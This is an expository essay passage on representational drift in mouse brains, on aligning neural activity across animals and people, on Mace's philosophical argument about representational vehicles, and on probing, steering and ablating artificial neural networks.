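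The researchers also gave mice shocks with one smell but not with another. The mice kept fleeing from the smell they had learned to fear, but the piriform cortex's response to it drifted by 1.2 degrees a day, about as fast as its responses to the other smells. Either something else in the brain compensated for the drift, or the mice did not rely on the piriform cortex to recognise the danger. The olfactory bulb also sends signals to several other areas, including part of the amygdala.

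### Place cells in a controlled world

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. From about 2013, researchers reported that place fields changed over days even when mice returned to the same maze. But a maze may smell different from day to day, and a mouse may run through it faster or slower. In *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such differences caused this drift.

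The researchers imaged neurons in CA1 while mice ran on a treadmill surrounded by five screens, which displayed the same virtual track every day. Simmons (2025), in *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain*, describes the other precautions they took to keep conditions constant. A cone over the nose supplied air with the same pine scent, white noise covered other sounds, and the cone and the water supply stayed in the same positions each day. In some experiments, the researchers varied the brightness of the screens or the strength of the scent. They could also compare runs at the same speed.

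According to the passage that Simmons quotes from the paper, the researchers identified 391 place cells in six mice on day 1, and 164 of them (41.9 per cent) had the same place fields on day 5. Differences in the surroundings or in the mice's behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Daniel Dombeck, who led the research, had expected a constant environment to make the cells more stable.

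Press accounts suggest that fewer cells were stable. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* reports that about 5 to 10 per cent of the recorded cells fired consistently in every round. This is probably a share of all the neurons recorded, most of which may not have been place cells, and consistency in every round is a stricter test than a match between two days. In University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds*, Dombeck says that the same experience "will involve different neurons every time". That is too strong if he means that no neurons are the same, since two in five place cells kept their fields.

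The cells also drifted by different amounts, and the best predictor was excitability, or how readily a neuron fires in response to its inputs. More excitable place cells drifted less over the following days. Excitability also affects which cells join a memory, as the experiments with CREB showed, so the same property might help recruit a cell and keep it in use. But the evidence is a correlation, and a more excitable cell may also be easier to detect as a place cell on both days, which would make it seem more stable.

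In *The Precision of Place Fields Governs Their Fate across Epochs of Experience* (2023), Chiu, Dong and colleagues examined 469 place fields in mice that ran along a familiar virtual track on two consecutive days. By the second day, 274 fields (58.4 per cent) were in the same place, 58 (12.4 per cent) had moved and 137 (29.2 per cent) had vanished. Fields that moved had been less precise on the first day: the points where the cell fired varied more from lap to lap. Fields that vanished had been about as precise as those that stayed.

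If every field had a 58.4 per cent chance of staying in the same place each night, and none returned after changing, only about 12 per cent would be unchanged after four nights (0.584⁴), but Climer and colleagues found that 41.9 per cent were. The comparison is rough because the two laboratories used different tracks and definitions, but it suggests either that some cells are much more stable than others or that some fields vanish and come back. The findings on excitability favour a stable minority of cells.

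Even in virtual reality, the mouse itself changes between days. By day 5 it has run the track more times than on day 1, and it may be less attentive or more confident of a reward. Chiu and colleagues also analysed recordings from mice whose reward was suddenly removed, and found that place fields moved or vanished within the same session although the track looked the same. Climer and colleagues therefore rule out changes in the environment as the main cause of drift more convincingly than they rule out changes in the mouse.

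### Cells that keep their direction

Other neurons in the brain's navigation system drift much less. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, wherever it is. Adrien Peyrache's group at the Montreal Neurological Institute imaged these cells in the post-subiculum, an area that ultimately sends signals to the hippocampus. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* reports that the cells kept their preferred directions while mice explored a circular enclosure five days a week for four weeks. When mice returned after up to six weeks of exploring other places, the cells mostly had their old preferences, with some drift. A single visit to a new enclosure established a preferred direction that remained four weeks later.

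When mice visited four enclosures in rotation, the preferred directions of individual cells drifted more, but the angle between any two cells' preferred directions stayed the same. If one cell's preference shifted from north to north-east, a cell that had preferred east would shift to south-east. One would expect this coordination if connections between the cells kept their preferred directions fixed relative to one another. A 2015 study by the same group had found that the cells' activity corresponds to particular directions even while a mouse sleeps.

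Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge points out that the method excluded cells that lost their response from one day to the next. He considers the method valid but does not think it demonstrates an absence of drift. The place fields that Chiu and colleagues followed show that such an exclusion can make a map look much more stable. Of all 469 fields, 274 were stable, or 58 per cent. Without the 137 that vanished, the stable fields make up 83 per cent of the remaining 332. The coordinated shifts of the head-direction cells are harder to attribute to this exclusion, because cells that had each drifted independently would not keep the same differences between their directions.

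### Behaviour, gaze and other learning

Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's behaviour. Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath argued in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) that arousal and running affect the activity of neurons in many areas at once. If a mouse is more alert on one day than on another, neurons in its visual cortex will respond differently to the same picture, even if the features each neuron responds to best have not changed. They found similar drift in areas such as CA1, where neurons did not respond reliably to the pictures at all, so the drift there could hardly be a change in how those neurons represented the pictures. Tobias Rose of the University of Bonn Medical Center has presented evidence that where a mouse looks also explains some of the drift in its visual cortex, because a shift in gaze changes which part of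 the picture each neuron receives.

These explanations work less well for smell. A change in alertness should affect responses to familiar and unfamiliar smells similarly in the same session, but in Schoonover's mice the response to unfamiliar smells drifted more than twice as fast. A change in alertness would also have to explain why the drift kept accumulating for a month.

Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex is always learning, so each new smell alters some connections and changes the responses to other smells that depend on them. An animal's daily experience of its cage could therefore gradually overwrite the response to a smell it has not met for a week. Freeman explained the change in the sawdust map in a similar way. Schoonover's hypothesis seems to predict that more new experience will cause more drift. But in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal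 representational drift*, Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv found that new experiences elsewhere reduced the hippocampus's drift in a familiar environment. The two areas may drift for different reasons.

Dombeck has suggested that drift in the hippocampus is useful because it gives similar experiences on different days different patterns of activity, which lets a person remember today's walk to work separately from yesterday's. On this hypothesis, some of what researchers call drift would carry information about time, and the memory of the route itself might stay the same from day to day.

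### Turnover inside an engram

The set of cells that takes part in a memory also changes soon after learning. Goldbaum (2024), in *Research into nature of memory reveals how cells that store information*, describes experiments by Tomé, Roy and colleagues, whose computer model of memory formation predicted that fewer engram cells would be active at recall over the hours after learning. They then put mice in two boxes with different smells and lighting, and gave them a mild shock in one. A few hours later the mice froze in both boxes, but by 12 hours they froze only in the box where they had been shocked. The researchers labelled active cells in the hippocampus and found that fewer of them fired again at recall as time passed, as the model predicted.

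Roy's explanation is that the brain recruits more neurons than it needs during learning and later drops some, which makes the engrams for similar experiences more distinct. This would help explain why most labelled cells stay silent at recall. The loss of neurons isn't drift in the usual sense, because the mice's behaviour changed along with the cells.

Sangyoon Ko, Paul Frankland and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the hippocampal circuits that hold a memory keep changing. The adult mouse hippocampus produces new neurons. According to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *New research reveals that memories continue to evolve in the brain*, these neurons gradually join the circuits of existing memories and change how the parts of the hippocampus communicate. As they join, the memory becomes less detailed and more general, so it can guide behaviour in similar situations.

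The mice in the first experiment became better at telling two boxes apart, while the memories of those in the second became less specific. The results are compatible because the improvement happened within hours and the loss of detail came later. But both changes make it harder to re-identify a memory. If a mouse's fear of one box becomes a fear of boxes in general, the memory's content has changed as well as the cells. An experimenter who finds different cells active could then be seeing either the old memory carried by new cells or a somewhat different memory.

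### When a changing pattern carries the same message

Neurons elsewhere in the brain have to respond appropriately to activity that drifts. Suppose one of them adds up the firing rates of the two neurons that responded to banana. Those rates are 8 and 2 on day 1, and 3 and 7 on day 20. Treated as vectors, the two responses are 53 degrees apart, which an experimenter would count as a large drift, but the neuron that adds them receives a total of 10 on both days.

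The example works because the first neuron lost exactly as much as the second gained. In general, a fixed readout is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, like a linear decoder, so drift leaves the result unchanged if the weighted changes add up to zero. Rule and colleagues describe such changes as lying in a "null coding space", which can be very large in large populations. If the rest of the brain reads only 10 different sums from 1,000 neurons, the activity can change in 990 independent directions without affecting any of those sums.

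Drift also has to preserve the differences between messages. Suppose that on day 1 the smell of sawdust produces rates of 1 and 3, for a total of 4, which the readout can distinguish from banana's 10. If sawdust produces rates of 6 and 4 on day 20, its total is also 10. The message for banana is unchanged, but the readout can no longer distinguish the two smells.

If the activity of the 1,000 neurons changed in a random direction, about a tenth of the length of that change would lie along the 10 directions that matter to a fixed readout, and the errors would build up over time. A fixed readout therefore needs something to keep the drift out of those directions. It could also give most weight to a stable minority of cells, such as the more excitable place cells.

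In the piriform cortex, a fixed decoder trained on the recorded neurons' activity on earlier days performs near chance after a month. But Schoonover's team recorded only about 60 neurons in each mouse, and a sum over many more could in principle have stayed the same. Similarly, someone who recorded only the first neuron in the banana example would see its firing fall from 8 to 3 and might conclude that the message was lost.

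If drift does change the total, the readout has to change too. Suppose banana produces rates of 3 and 4 on day 20, for a total of 7. The downstream neuron could recover the old total of 10 if the weight on the first neuron's rate doubled, since 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. When the mouse smells banana again, the olfactory bulb could provide a stable signal that helps correct the weights. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that between encounters, the brain might replay old patterns of activity and use them to update the readout. Keeping the readout correct would be hardest for a memory that an animal rarely uses.

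Correction would be easier if the relations between patterns stayed the same while the neurons changed, as when someone turns a map without altering the distances on it. A single adjustment could then restore every message. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between responses to different smells also changed over the month, although they had deliberately chosen very different smells. Two conference abstracts take the other side. In *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, Schaffer (2023) argues against reading drift as a loss of these relations, and in *Representational drift in hippocampal CA1 is geometrically preserved*, Sylte (2026) reports that they survive in the hippocampus. In the preprint *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked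 more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex over 47 days. They found drift in all four regions, but also that the geometry of the population's activity mirrored the shape of the maze. If such a geometry lasts, researchers can use it to align activity from different days, as they also try to do for different animals.

If the readout changes along with the cells, neither the active neurons nor the weights stay constant, but their combined effect, such as a mouse's flight from a smell, remains the same. To show that this is still the same representation, an experimenter would have to track both the drifting cells and the neurons that receive their signals. Most studies of drift record only the drifting cells.

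## Whether different brains share a representation

No two mice have the same neurons, so recognising one mouse's memory in another is harder than following a drifting pattern within a single mouse. In *The empty brain*, the psychologist Robert Epstein (2016) thinks the task is daunting almost beyond imagination. He argues that if two people hear Beethoven's Fifth Symphony at the same concert, their brains will almost certainly change in "completely different" ways, because each change builds on a structure shaped by a lifetime of other experiences. He calls this the uniqueness problem, and says the change might involve a thousand neurons or a million, in a different pattern in every brain.

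Epstein also denies that brains contain representations. In a classroom exercise, he asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory and then to draw one taped to the board. The drawing from memory is typically far worse, and he concludes that the brain stores no picture of the bill. But he accepts that seeing dollar bills changed the student's brain in an orderly way that let her make the drawing. That change is an engram, which doesn't have to be an exact copy of the bill, and his exercise is evidence only against an exact copy. A brain also doesn't have to resemble a desktop computer to process information, since genomes and immune systems seem to process it too, as Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) points out.

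The uniqueness problem combines a modest claim, that no two brains change in exactly the same way, with a bold one, that the changes have nothing useful in common. The experiments with CREB support the modest claim, because the researchers could influence which of a mouse's neurons joined a memory. For the bold claim, Epstein cites Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), in which people retold the same story differently, and the differences grew over time. But people who remember different things ought to have different traces. Testing the bold claim requires comparing the brains of people who remember the same thing, which Bartlett could not do.

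### Different circuits with the same output

The best-studied case of degeneracy is a small cluster of neurons that controls part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm. They built a computer model with three neurons and seven synapses, chose five or six versions of each neuron and strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

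About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then compared these with recordings of the rhythm from 99 lobsters, and kept only the circuits that fell within the lobsters' normal range on 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. Some of these had almost the same rhythm even though their synapses differed in strength by a factor of three or more.

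These results support Epstein's modest claim and count against his bold one. Very different circuits can do the same job, but nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed. One synapse between two of the follower neurons was almost always weak in the circuits that worked, as it is in real lobsters. Most of the other synapses could have any strength if the rest of the circuit suited it.

Real animals vary in a similar way. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* reports large differences between animals in the electrical properties of the same identifiable neuron. According to *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, crab neurons differ up to fivefold in how much RNA they make for particular ion channels, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. But certain pairs of these RNAs rise and fall together, and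 each type of neuron may have its own characteristic set of pairs. A researcher would therefore find much more in common between two such cells by comparing the relations between the amounts than by comparing the amounts themselves.

The pyloric rhythm is a simple repeating pattern, not a memory. A circuit that distinguishes thousands of faces may tolerate less variation, or there may be even more ways to build one that works.

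### Areas in different places

Human brains also differ on a much larger scale. In 2016 Matthew Glasser, David Van Essen and colleagues used several kinds of scan to divide each side of the cortex into 180 areas. They trained software to recognise each area by its structure, activity and connections, and it detected 96.6 per cent of the areas in people whose scans were not used in training. Some areas were in unusual places. In a minority of people, for example, area 55b, which is involved in language, was in a different position relative to its neighbours or was split in two.

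Averaging brain scans can mislead researchers when the same kind of response occurs in different places in different people. Suppose a patch that responds to faces is 6 millimetres wide, and its centre lies 10 millimetres further back in one person than in another. The patches don't overlap when the scans are aligned to a standard brain, so the average shows a weak response in both places, a pattern neither person has. Researchers can avoid this by finding the patch in each person separately and then comparing the patches.

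Even so, some memories produce similar patterns in brains matched only by anatomy. In 2017 Janice Chen, Uri Hasson and colleagues showed people a 50-minute television programme and then scanned them while they described it aloud from memory. In several areas, a person's pattern of activity while recalling a scene was more similar to other people's patterns for that scene than to their patterns for other scenes. The experiment resembles Epstein's example of two people at the same concert, and the result is direct evidence against the claim that the changes in their brains are completely different. But each point in such a scan averages the activity of a vast number of neurons, so people's patterns could match at this scale even if every cell differed.

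### How reliable a scan of one person is

If a scan gives one result for a person today and another in three months, a difference between two people's scans may not reflect a lasting difference between their brains. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, examined how well fMRI scans during a task agree when people repeat them. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. For two sessions, it is

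ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B is the variation between people and E is the variation left over within them from one session to the next. It is 1 if the differences between people are the same both times, and around 0 if they are no larger than the noise. By a common convention, anything below 0.4 is poor.

Reliability averaged 0.397 in the published studies that reported all their results. It averaged 0.705 in studies that reported only results above some minimum, which shows how much selective reporting can make a method look more reliable than it is. Elliott and colleagues also analysed newer scans of 65 people, who between them did 11 common tasks and repeated them two to five months later on average. Agreement between the first and repeat scans, in the region each task was supposed to activate, ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Measurements of brain structure were far more reliable, at about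 0.95 for the average thickness of the cortex.

Each task still activated the expected region when the researchers averaged the results across people. A task can activate the amygdala in nearly everyone without reliably showing whose amygdala responds most. The ICC can also be low because people are alike. If B is 3 and E is 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the people were more similar, so that B was 2, the ICC would fall to 0.33 with no increase in noise. Elliott and colleagues note that psychologists designed these tasks to produce the same response in everyone. Poor reliability is therefore a reason to distrust claims about how one person's brain differs from another's, but it isn't evidence that brains have little in common.

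Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, examined whether differences between brains correlate with differences in mental abilities or symptoms. In scans of 3,928 children, the typical correlation between a brain measurement and such a trait was 0.01. The largest that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the trait. With 25 people, a common size for such studies, chance could move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two laboratories could report opposite findings about the same trait.

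Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that methods combining signals from many parts of the brain can give replicable results with fewer people. Longer scans also help. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted traits from functional connectivity, which lesion network mapping also uses. In one dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33 with 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each. Scanning 200 people for 58 minutes raised it to 0.40, and scanning 700 people for 14 minutes raised it to 0.45. Adding people helps more than lengthening scans because part of the error shrinks only as the number of people grows, while the rest shrinks with the total scanning time. But recruiting people is expensive, so Ooi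 and colleagues recommend scans of at least 30 minutes.

McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes the longer scans but doubts that they measure the right thing. Researchers average a person's connectivity over the whole scan as if it were a fixed trait, like height. If the brain moves between several states, two people could have the same average but pass through different states or switch between them at different rates. A longer scan would make the average more precise but would not reveal this difference.

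All of these studies concern traits that differ between people. A separate question is whether two people represent the same film in the same way. Researchers study this by comparing responses to many events at once.

### Lining up two recordings

Suppose two mice each meet a box, a smell and a tone while a researcher records two neurons in each mouse. The neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

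| Event | Two neurons in mouse A | Two neurons in mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 and 2 | 6 and 1 |
| Smell | 4 and 2 | 6 and 4 |
| Tone | 1 and 6 | 2 and 1 |

Every rate is different in mouse B. But if each pair of rates is a point on a graph, the distances between the points are the same in both mice: 3 from box to smell, 4 from box to tone and 5 from smell to tone. Rotating mouse A's graph a quarter turn and then sliding it sideways puts its points exactly on mouse B's. Mouse B's first rate is 8 minus mouse A's second rate, and mouse B's second rate is mouse A's first rate.

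With real recordings the match is never perfect, so researchers look for the rotation that brings the two sets of points as close together as possible. They put mouse A's responses in a table X, with a row for each event and a column for each neuron, and mouse B's in a table Y. They subtract each neuron's average, which takes care of the sliding, and then find the R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

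The first expression adds up the squared differences between A's rotated responses and B's responses. The condition on the right allows R to rotate or reflect the points but not to stretch them, so the distances between them stay the same. The best R can be calculated exactly with singular value decomposition, which splits the product XᵀY into three tables, USVᵀ. R is then UVᵀ. If the recordings contain different numbers of neurons, researchers usually first reduce both to the same small number of axes, for example with principal components analysis.

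A rule that fits well is weak evidence of a shared representation until it correctly predicts responses that weren't used to fit it. Suppose a new stimulus, a flash of light, makes mouse A's neurons fire at 3 and 5. The rule above predicts 3 and 3 for mouse B. If B's neurons fire at about those rates, the similarity between the mice isn't just a product of the fitting. If they fire at 7 and 6, the earlier match was probably a coincidence.

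A more flexible fit is more likely to match by coincidence. If researchers record 100 neurons in each mouse during only 50 events, and allow any weights instead of just rotations, they can almost always turn A's responses into B's exactly, even if B's are random numbers. Many studies of neurons use a more flexible method of this kind, canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of A's activity and of B's activity that rise and fall together as closely as possible. It can stretch some axes and shrink others, so a high score doesn't mean the distances match.

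### What survives the tests

In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, a method that rotates different people's brain responses into a common space. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and applied the method to responses in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. They fitted the rotations to one half of the film. In the other half, they tried to identify which 18-second segment a person was watching by comparing that person's responses with everyone else's. They were right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when they matched the brains only by anatomy and less than 1 per cent expected from guessing.

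They also applied the rotations from the film to separate experiments with still pictures. A decoder trained on other people's responses identified which of seven kinds of face or object a person was looking at about 64 per cent of the time, the same as a decoder trained on that person's own responses. Matching the brains by anatomy instead gave 45 per cent, and guessing would have given 14 per cent. The rotations were fitted without any responses to the pictures, so the fitting could not have created this match.

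In 2020, Juan Gallego and colleagues applied the more flexible method to recordings of neurons in the motor areas of monkeys, which they followed for up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, and a decoder trained on one day's neurons soon failed to predict the monkey's reaching movements. After the researchers aligned recordings from different days, a decoder trained on an early day worked nearly as well on later days as one trained on those days. Like the work on drift, this result concerns one brain at different times, but the method doesn't depend on which neurons the electrodes reach.

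Mostafa Safaie, Gallego and colleagues therefore applied it to different animals in 2023. They aligned motor cortex activity across monkeys making similar reaching movements, and across mice making similar forelimb movements. A decoder trained on one animal could then predict another animal's movements. This also worked while monkeys were planning to move but keeping still, so the match could not simply reflect signals coming back from a moving arm.

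Safaie and colleagues tested whether producing the same movement requires similar neural activity. They trained artificial neural networks to produce the same movements while penalising them for having similar internal activity, and the networks learned to make the movements with dissimilar activity. Similar behaviour therefore did not guarantee similar activity, so the animals' shared geometry needs some further explanation. The researchers suggest that members of a species develop their circuits in similar ways.

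The hippocampus is a harder test, because the location each place cell responds to seems almost random in each animal. In 2021 Hung-Tu Chen, Jeremy Manning and Matthijs van der Meer recorded neural activity in rats running a T-shaped maze. They predicted one rat's activity on right turns from its activity on left turns and the relation between left-turn and right-turn activity in a second rat. These predictions were better than those made after scrambling that relation, and better than those made from the first rat's data alone. Scrambling would have preserved any general tendency of neurons to be active in mazes, so the rats must have shared something about how activity on the two turns is related.

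In 2025, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels aligned people's visual areas using only each person's map of where things appear in the field of view, so colour played no part in the alignment. A decoder trained on other people's responses to colour could then predict above chance which colour a person was seeing. In a preprint from the same year, Spalding, Gregory Cogan and colleagues aligned recordings made from electrodes on the surface of several patients' brains as they spoke. Decoders trained on the combined data identified speech sounds more accurately than decoders trained on one patient, which suggests the method could help people who have lost their speech.

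High similarity scores can still mislead. Also in 2025, Nathan Cloos, Christopher Cueva and colleagues adjusted artificial data step by step to make them score as more similar to real neural recordings. On several popular measures, the artificial data reached high scores before they contained the task information found in the recordings. The largest patterns in a recording dominate such scores, but the task information may lie in smaller ones. No single score counted as good on every measure and dataset, so a published similarity such as 0.8 means little without a comparison.

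### Whether the geometry is in the brain

Activity in two brains can have the same geometry simply because both brains respond to the same world. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one put 10, 20 and 30 degrees in the same order and with the same spacing, although they work quite differently inside. Similarly, the geometry of mouse activity that Peters, Hope and colleagues described in 2026 mirrored the shape of the maze. Two mice would probably have similar geometries just because they kept track of their positions in that maze.

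The television experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation for people. In many brain areas, the patterns of two people recalling a scene were more alike than the patterns of recalling it and watching it. Memory had apparently altered the patterns in a similar way in different people. Some of this similarity might come from people choosing similar words, since they described the scenes aloud during the scan.

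The geometry of neural activity, such as the distance between two patterns, is a fact about the brain to the extent that it affects how well neurons can distinguish the patterns. If the patterns for a dangerous box and a harmless one are close together, random variation in firing will often blur them, and the neurons that receive the signals will have trouble telling the boxes apart. The distance is not an extra object beside the neurons, just as the distance between two towns is not a third object beside the towns.

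But the same recording can yield many geometries, and the researcher chooses among them. The distances depend on which neurons the electrodes reached, how long a period the researcher averaged over, and whether a neuron that fires 50 times a second counts for more than one that fires five times. Principal component analysis keeps the axes along which activity varies most, but the rest of the brain may rely on others, so two mice could match on the axes the researcher kept and differ on those their brains use.

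### Mace's argument against realism about vehicles

This freedom of choice is central to an argument by Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. Her targets are philosophers such as Egan and Burnston, who are realists about the vehicles of representation. She argues as follows:

1. Scientists have good reason to think something is real when they can detect it repeatedly, at different times, in different settings and with different tools. Otherwise it might be an error or a product of one method.
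2. A realist about vehicles therefore needs researchers to re-identify the same vehicle in this way, including in other brains.
3. No two patterns of neural activity are exactly alike, so re-identifying one means judging that two patterns are similar in the respects that matter.
4. Researchers don't yet know which respects matter. In practice they coarse-grain, by averaging over animals, smoothing out the timing of spikes or counting any active cluster in the right region.
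5. Coarse-graining may discard the very detail that does the representing, or lump together several different vehicles.
6. So a successful match between coarse-grained patterns does not show that researchers have found a real vehicle.

Suppose two neurons each fire ten times in a second, one at regular intervals and the other in a single rapid burst. A researcher who counts spikes will say that they did the same thing. That is right if the neurons that receive the signals respond only to the total, but if they respond only to bursts, the two patterns have different effects and counting spikes would not reveal the difference. The researcher can't tell from the count alone how the receiving neurons respond.

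In her later essay on memory, Mace uses *indefinity* for uncertainty about a vehicle's boundary and *disjunctivism* for uncertainty about whether the vehicle is the cells, their synapses or their molecules. Coarse-graining avoids indefinity, because a loose definition doesn't need an exact boundary, but it does not help with disjunctivism.

Mace considers three ways realists might do without re-identification. They might build an instrument that detects only real vehicles, but to check it they would already have to know which vehicles are real. They might look for a law connecting vehicles with behaviour, but if their method had produced the pattern they started with, the law would be based on a mistake. Or they might rely on manipulation, since something that has effects must exist. Mace accepts this principle but thinks present interventions change too many things at once to show which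 one had the effect, as when light makes a whole engram cell fire.

Mace's argument applies especially to alignment, because alignment is itself a form of coarse-graining. It ignores which neurons fired, and usually all but a few axes of their activity. A researcher who permits only rotations will count fewer brains as matching than one who also permits stretching, and the mathematics does not determine which to permit. Mace thinks neuroscientists can continue to sort patterns into types, and she offers rules for doing so. A type should capture something about how the brain performs a task, leave out the peculiarities of individual cells, be recognisable in other brains that do the same task, and help explain how they do it. She thinks this is enough for good science but not for realism about vehicles.

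### Whether coarse types can be real

Realists can reply that every science sorts its objects coarsely. Two glasses of water at 20 degrees have the same temperature, although their molecules differ in position and speed. Anatomists call two organs hearts although no cell in one matches a cell in the other. If ignoring detail made a type unreal, there would be no temperatures or hearts either, so Mace needs a reason to treat neural vehicles differently.

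Physicists can explain why the positions of individual molecules don't affect whether heat flows from one glass to another, but neuroscientists mostly can't yet explain which details of a pattern don't affect a memory. Mace describes this uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that is unusually hard to close, because researchers must already know what to compare before they can use the normal remedy of comparing results across methods.

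Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed another way to measure temperature, and that method needed checking too. Mace cites the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) on the general difficulty of measuring something that researchers can detect only indirectly, but Chang's history is largely one of success. Scientists started without knowing what temperature was, used crude instruments to build better ones, and corrected their early assumptions.

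Neuroscientists can make progress in the same way, by changing a detail that a coarse description omits and seeing whether the change has any effect. Prinz and her colleagues did this in their model of the pyloric circuit, and found that a description of the circuit can omit the exact strength of most synapses but must include the fact that one of them is weak. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* extends the approach to 100 model circuits with similar rhythms, and finds that they tolerate changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves. In living mice, an experiment by Inokuchi's group on two fear memories that shared engram cells showed that a list of the active cells can be too coarse a description.

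Mace is right that a match between two brains does not settle what the vehicle of the representation is, but experiments like Inokuchi's can narrow the choice. Most alignment studies have involved only recording and prediction. A researcher could also use mouse A's geometry to work out which artificial pattern of activity should make mouse B turn left in a maze, and then produce that pattern with light. If B turned left, and equally strong patterns that did not fit the geometry had no such effect, the shared geometry would have predicted behavior as well as neural activity.

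## Locating features and facts in artificial neural networks

Researchers can already do this kind of experiment on artificial neural networks, because they can read and change every part of one. If poor measurements were the only obstacle to locating representations, they should be easy to locate in these networks.

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes on a number called its activation. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −4 gets a total of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2. Many units pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. If a network has anything like an engram,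 it must be in the weights, and the activations are more like the firing of neurons.

A language model is a large network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. It keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to that vector. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

### Recording, lesions and stimulation

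Probing a network is like recording from a brain. Researchers give the network many inputs and train a decoder, called a probe, to predict a property of each input from the network's activations. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A linear probe predicted poorly whether each square held a black or a white disc, but a more complicated probe did well. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe also worked if they trained it to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The information had been in a simple format, but the first probes were trained to decode the wrong content. This supports Mace and Roskies's claim that researchers can't identify vehicles without assigning contents to them.

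Baker and colleagues note that computer scientists often call any activity inside a network a representation of its input. To show that the network also uses the information in that activity, researchers have to intervene. In steering, which resembles electrical stimulation, they change the activations while the network is running, usually by adding a chosen pattern. Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activations to change which disc the probe detected on one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

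Ablating part of a neural network resembles lesioning part of a brain. Researchers set a unit's activation to zero, or to its average if zero would be unusual for that unit, and see what the network can no longer do. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, later layers often made up for part of the loss without any further training. Ablation can therefore lead researchers to underestimate what a layer normally does, just as a lesion can if other brain areas compensate.

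These experiments have two advantages over experiments on animals. Researchers can record every unit, and they can rerun an input with only one activation changed. Apart from rounding errors, any difference in the output must come from that change. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their microprocessor, and removing its transistors one at a time still gave misleading results.

### Units, clusters and directions

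Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, but they still have to decide which patterns count as vehicles. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Nicholas Shea argues against the simplest candidate, the single unit. Units in the middle of a network tend to respond to odd mixtures of properties, and these mixtures are rarely the same in two networks trained on the same task. If the units were the vehicles, it would be hard to explain why both networks succeed.

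Shea proposes that the vehicles of representation are clusters of points in activation space. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Each output unit stood for one sound. In the layer before the output, the points for vowels lay in one broad group and the points for consonants in another, although no unit stood for "vowel" and nobody had trained the network to separate the two. The clusters matter to how the network works because the next layer applies the same weights to every point, so nearby points have similar effects.

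Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, also argues for being explicit about vehicles. He sets four requirements for sorting a network's activity into types, and Mace based her rules for brains on them. Like hers, his types must be able to occur in other systems that do the same task, but they must also help explain how a network handles new examples correctly. Clusters can meet both requirements. If a sound in a new word falls into the vowel cluster, the network treats it like other vowels, and the result is correct because the sound is a vowel.

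A researcher finds the clusters by giving the network examples, so a different set of examples might reveal different clusters. Shea accepts that examples have this role but insists that the vehicles must be physically similar inside the network. He also says that his theory doesn't extend to concepts that combine into complex thoughts. This is a serious limit for language models, because a text can have many properties at once. If a text can have or lack each of twenty independent properties, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or more than a million, and each would need its own cluster.

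Researchers who study language models usually look for features as directions in the network's activity. A feature is a property of the input that this activity is said to represent, and moving further along its direction means that the feature is more strongly present. A text that is both French and angry can be represented by the sum of the French vector and the anger vector, so twenty directions are enough for the roughly one million combinations of twenty features that can each be present or absent.

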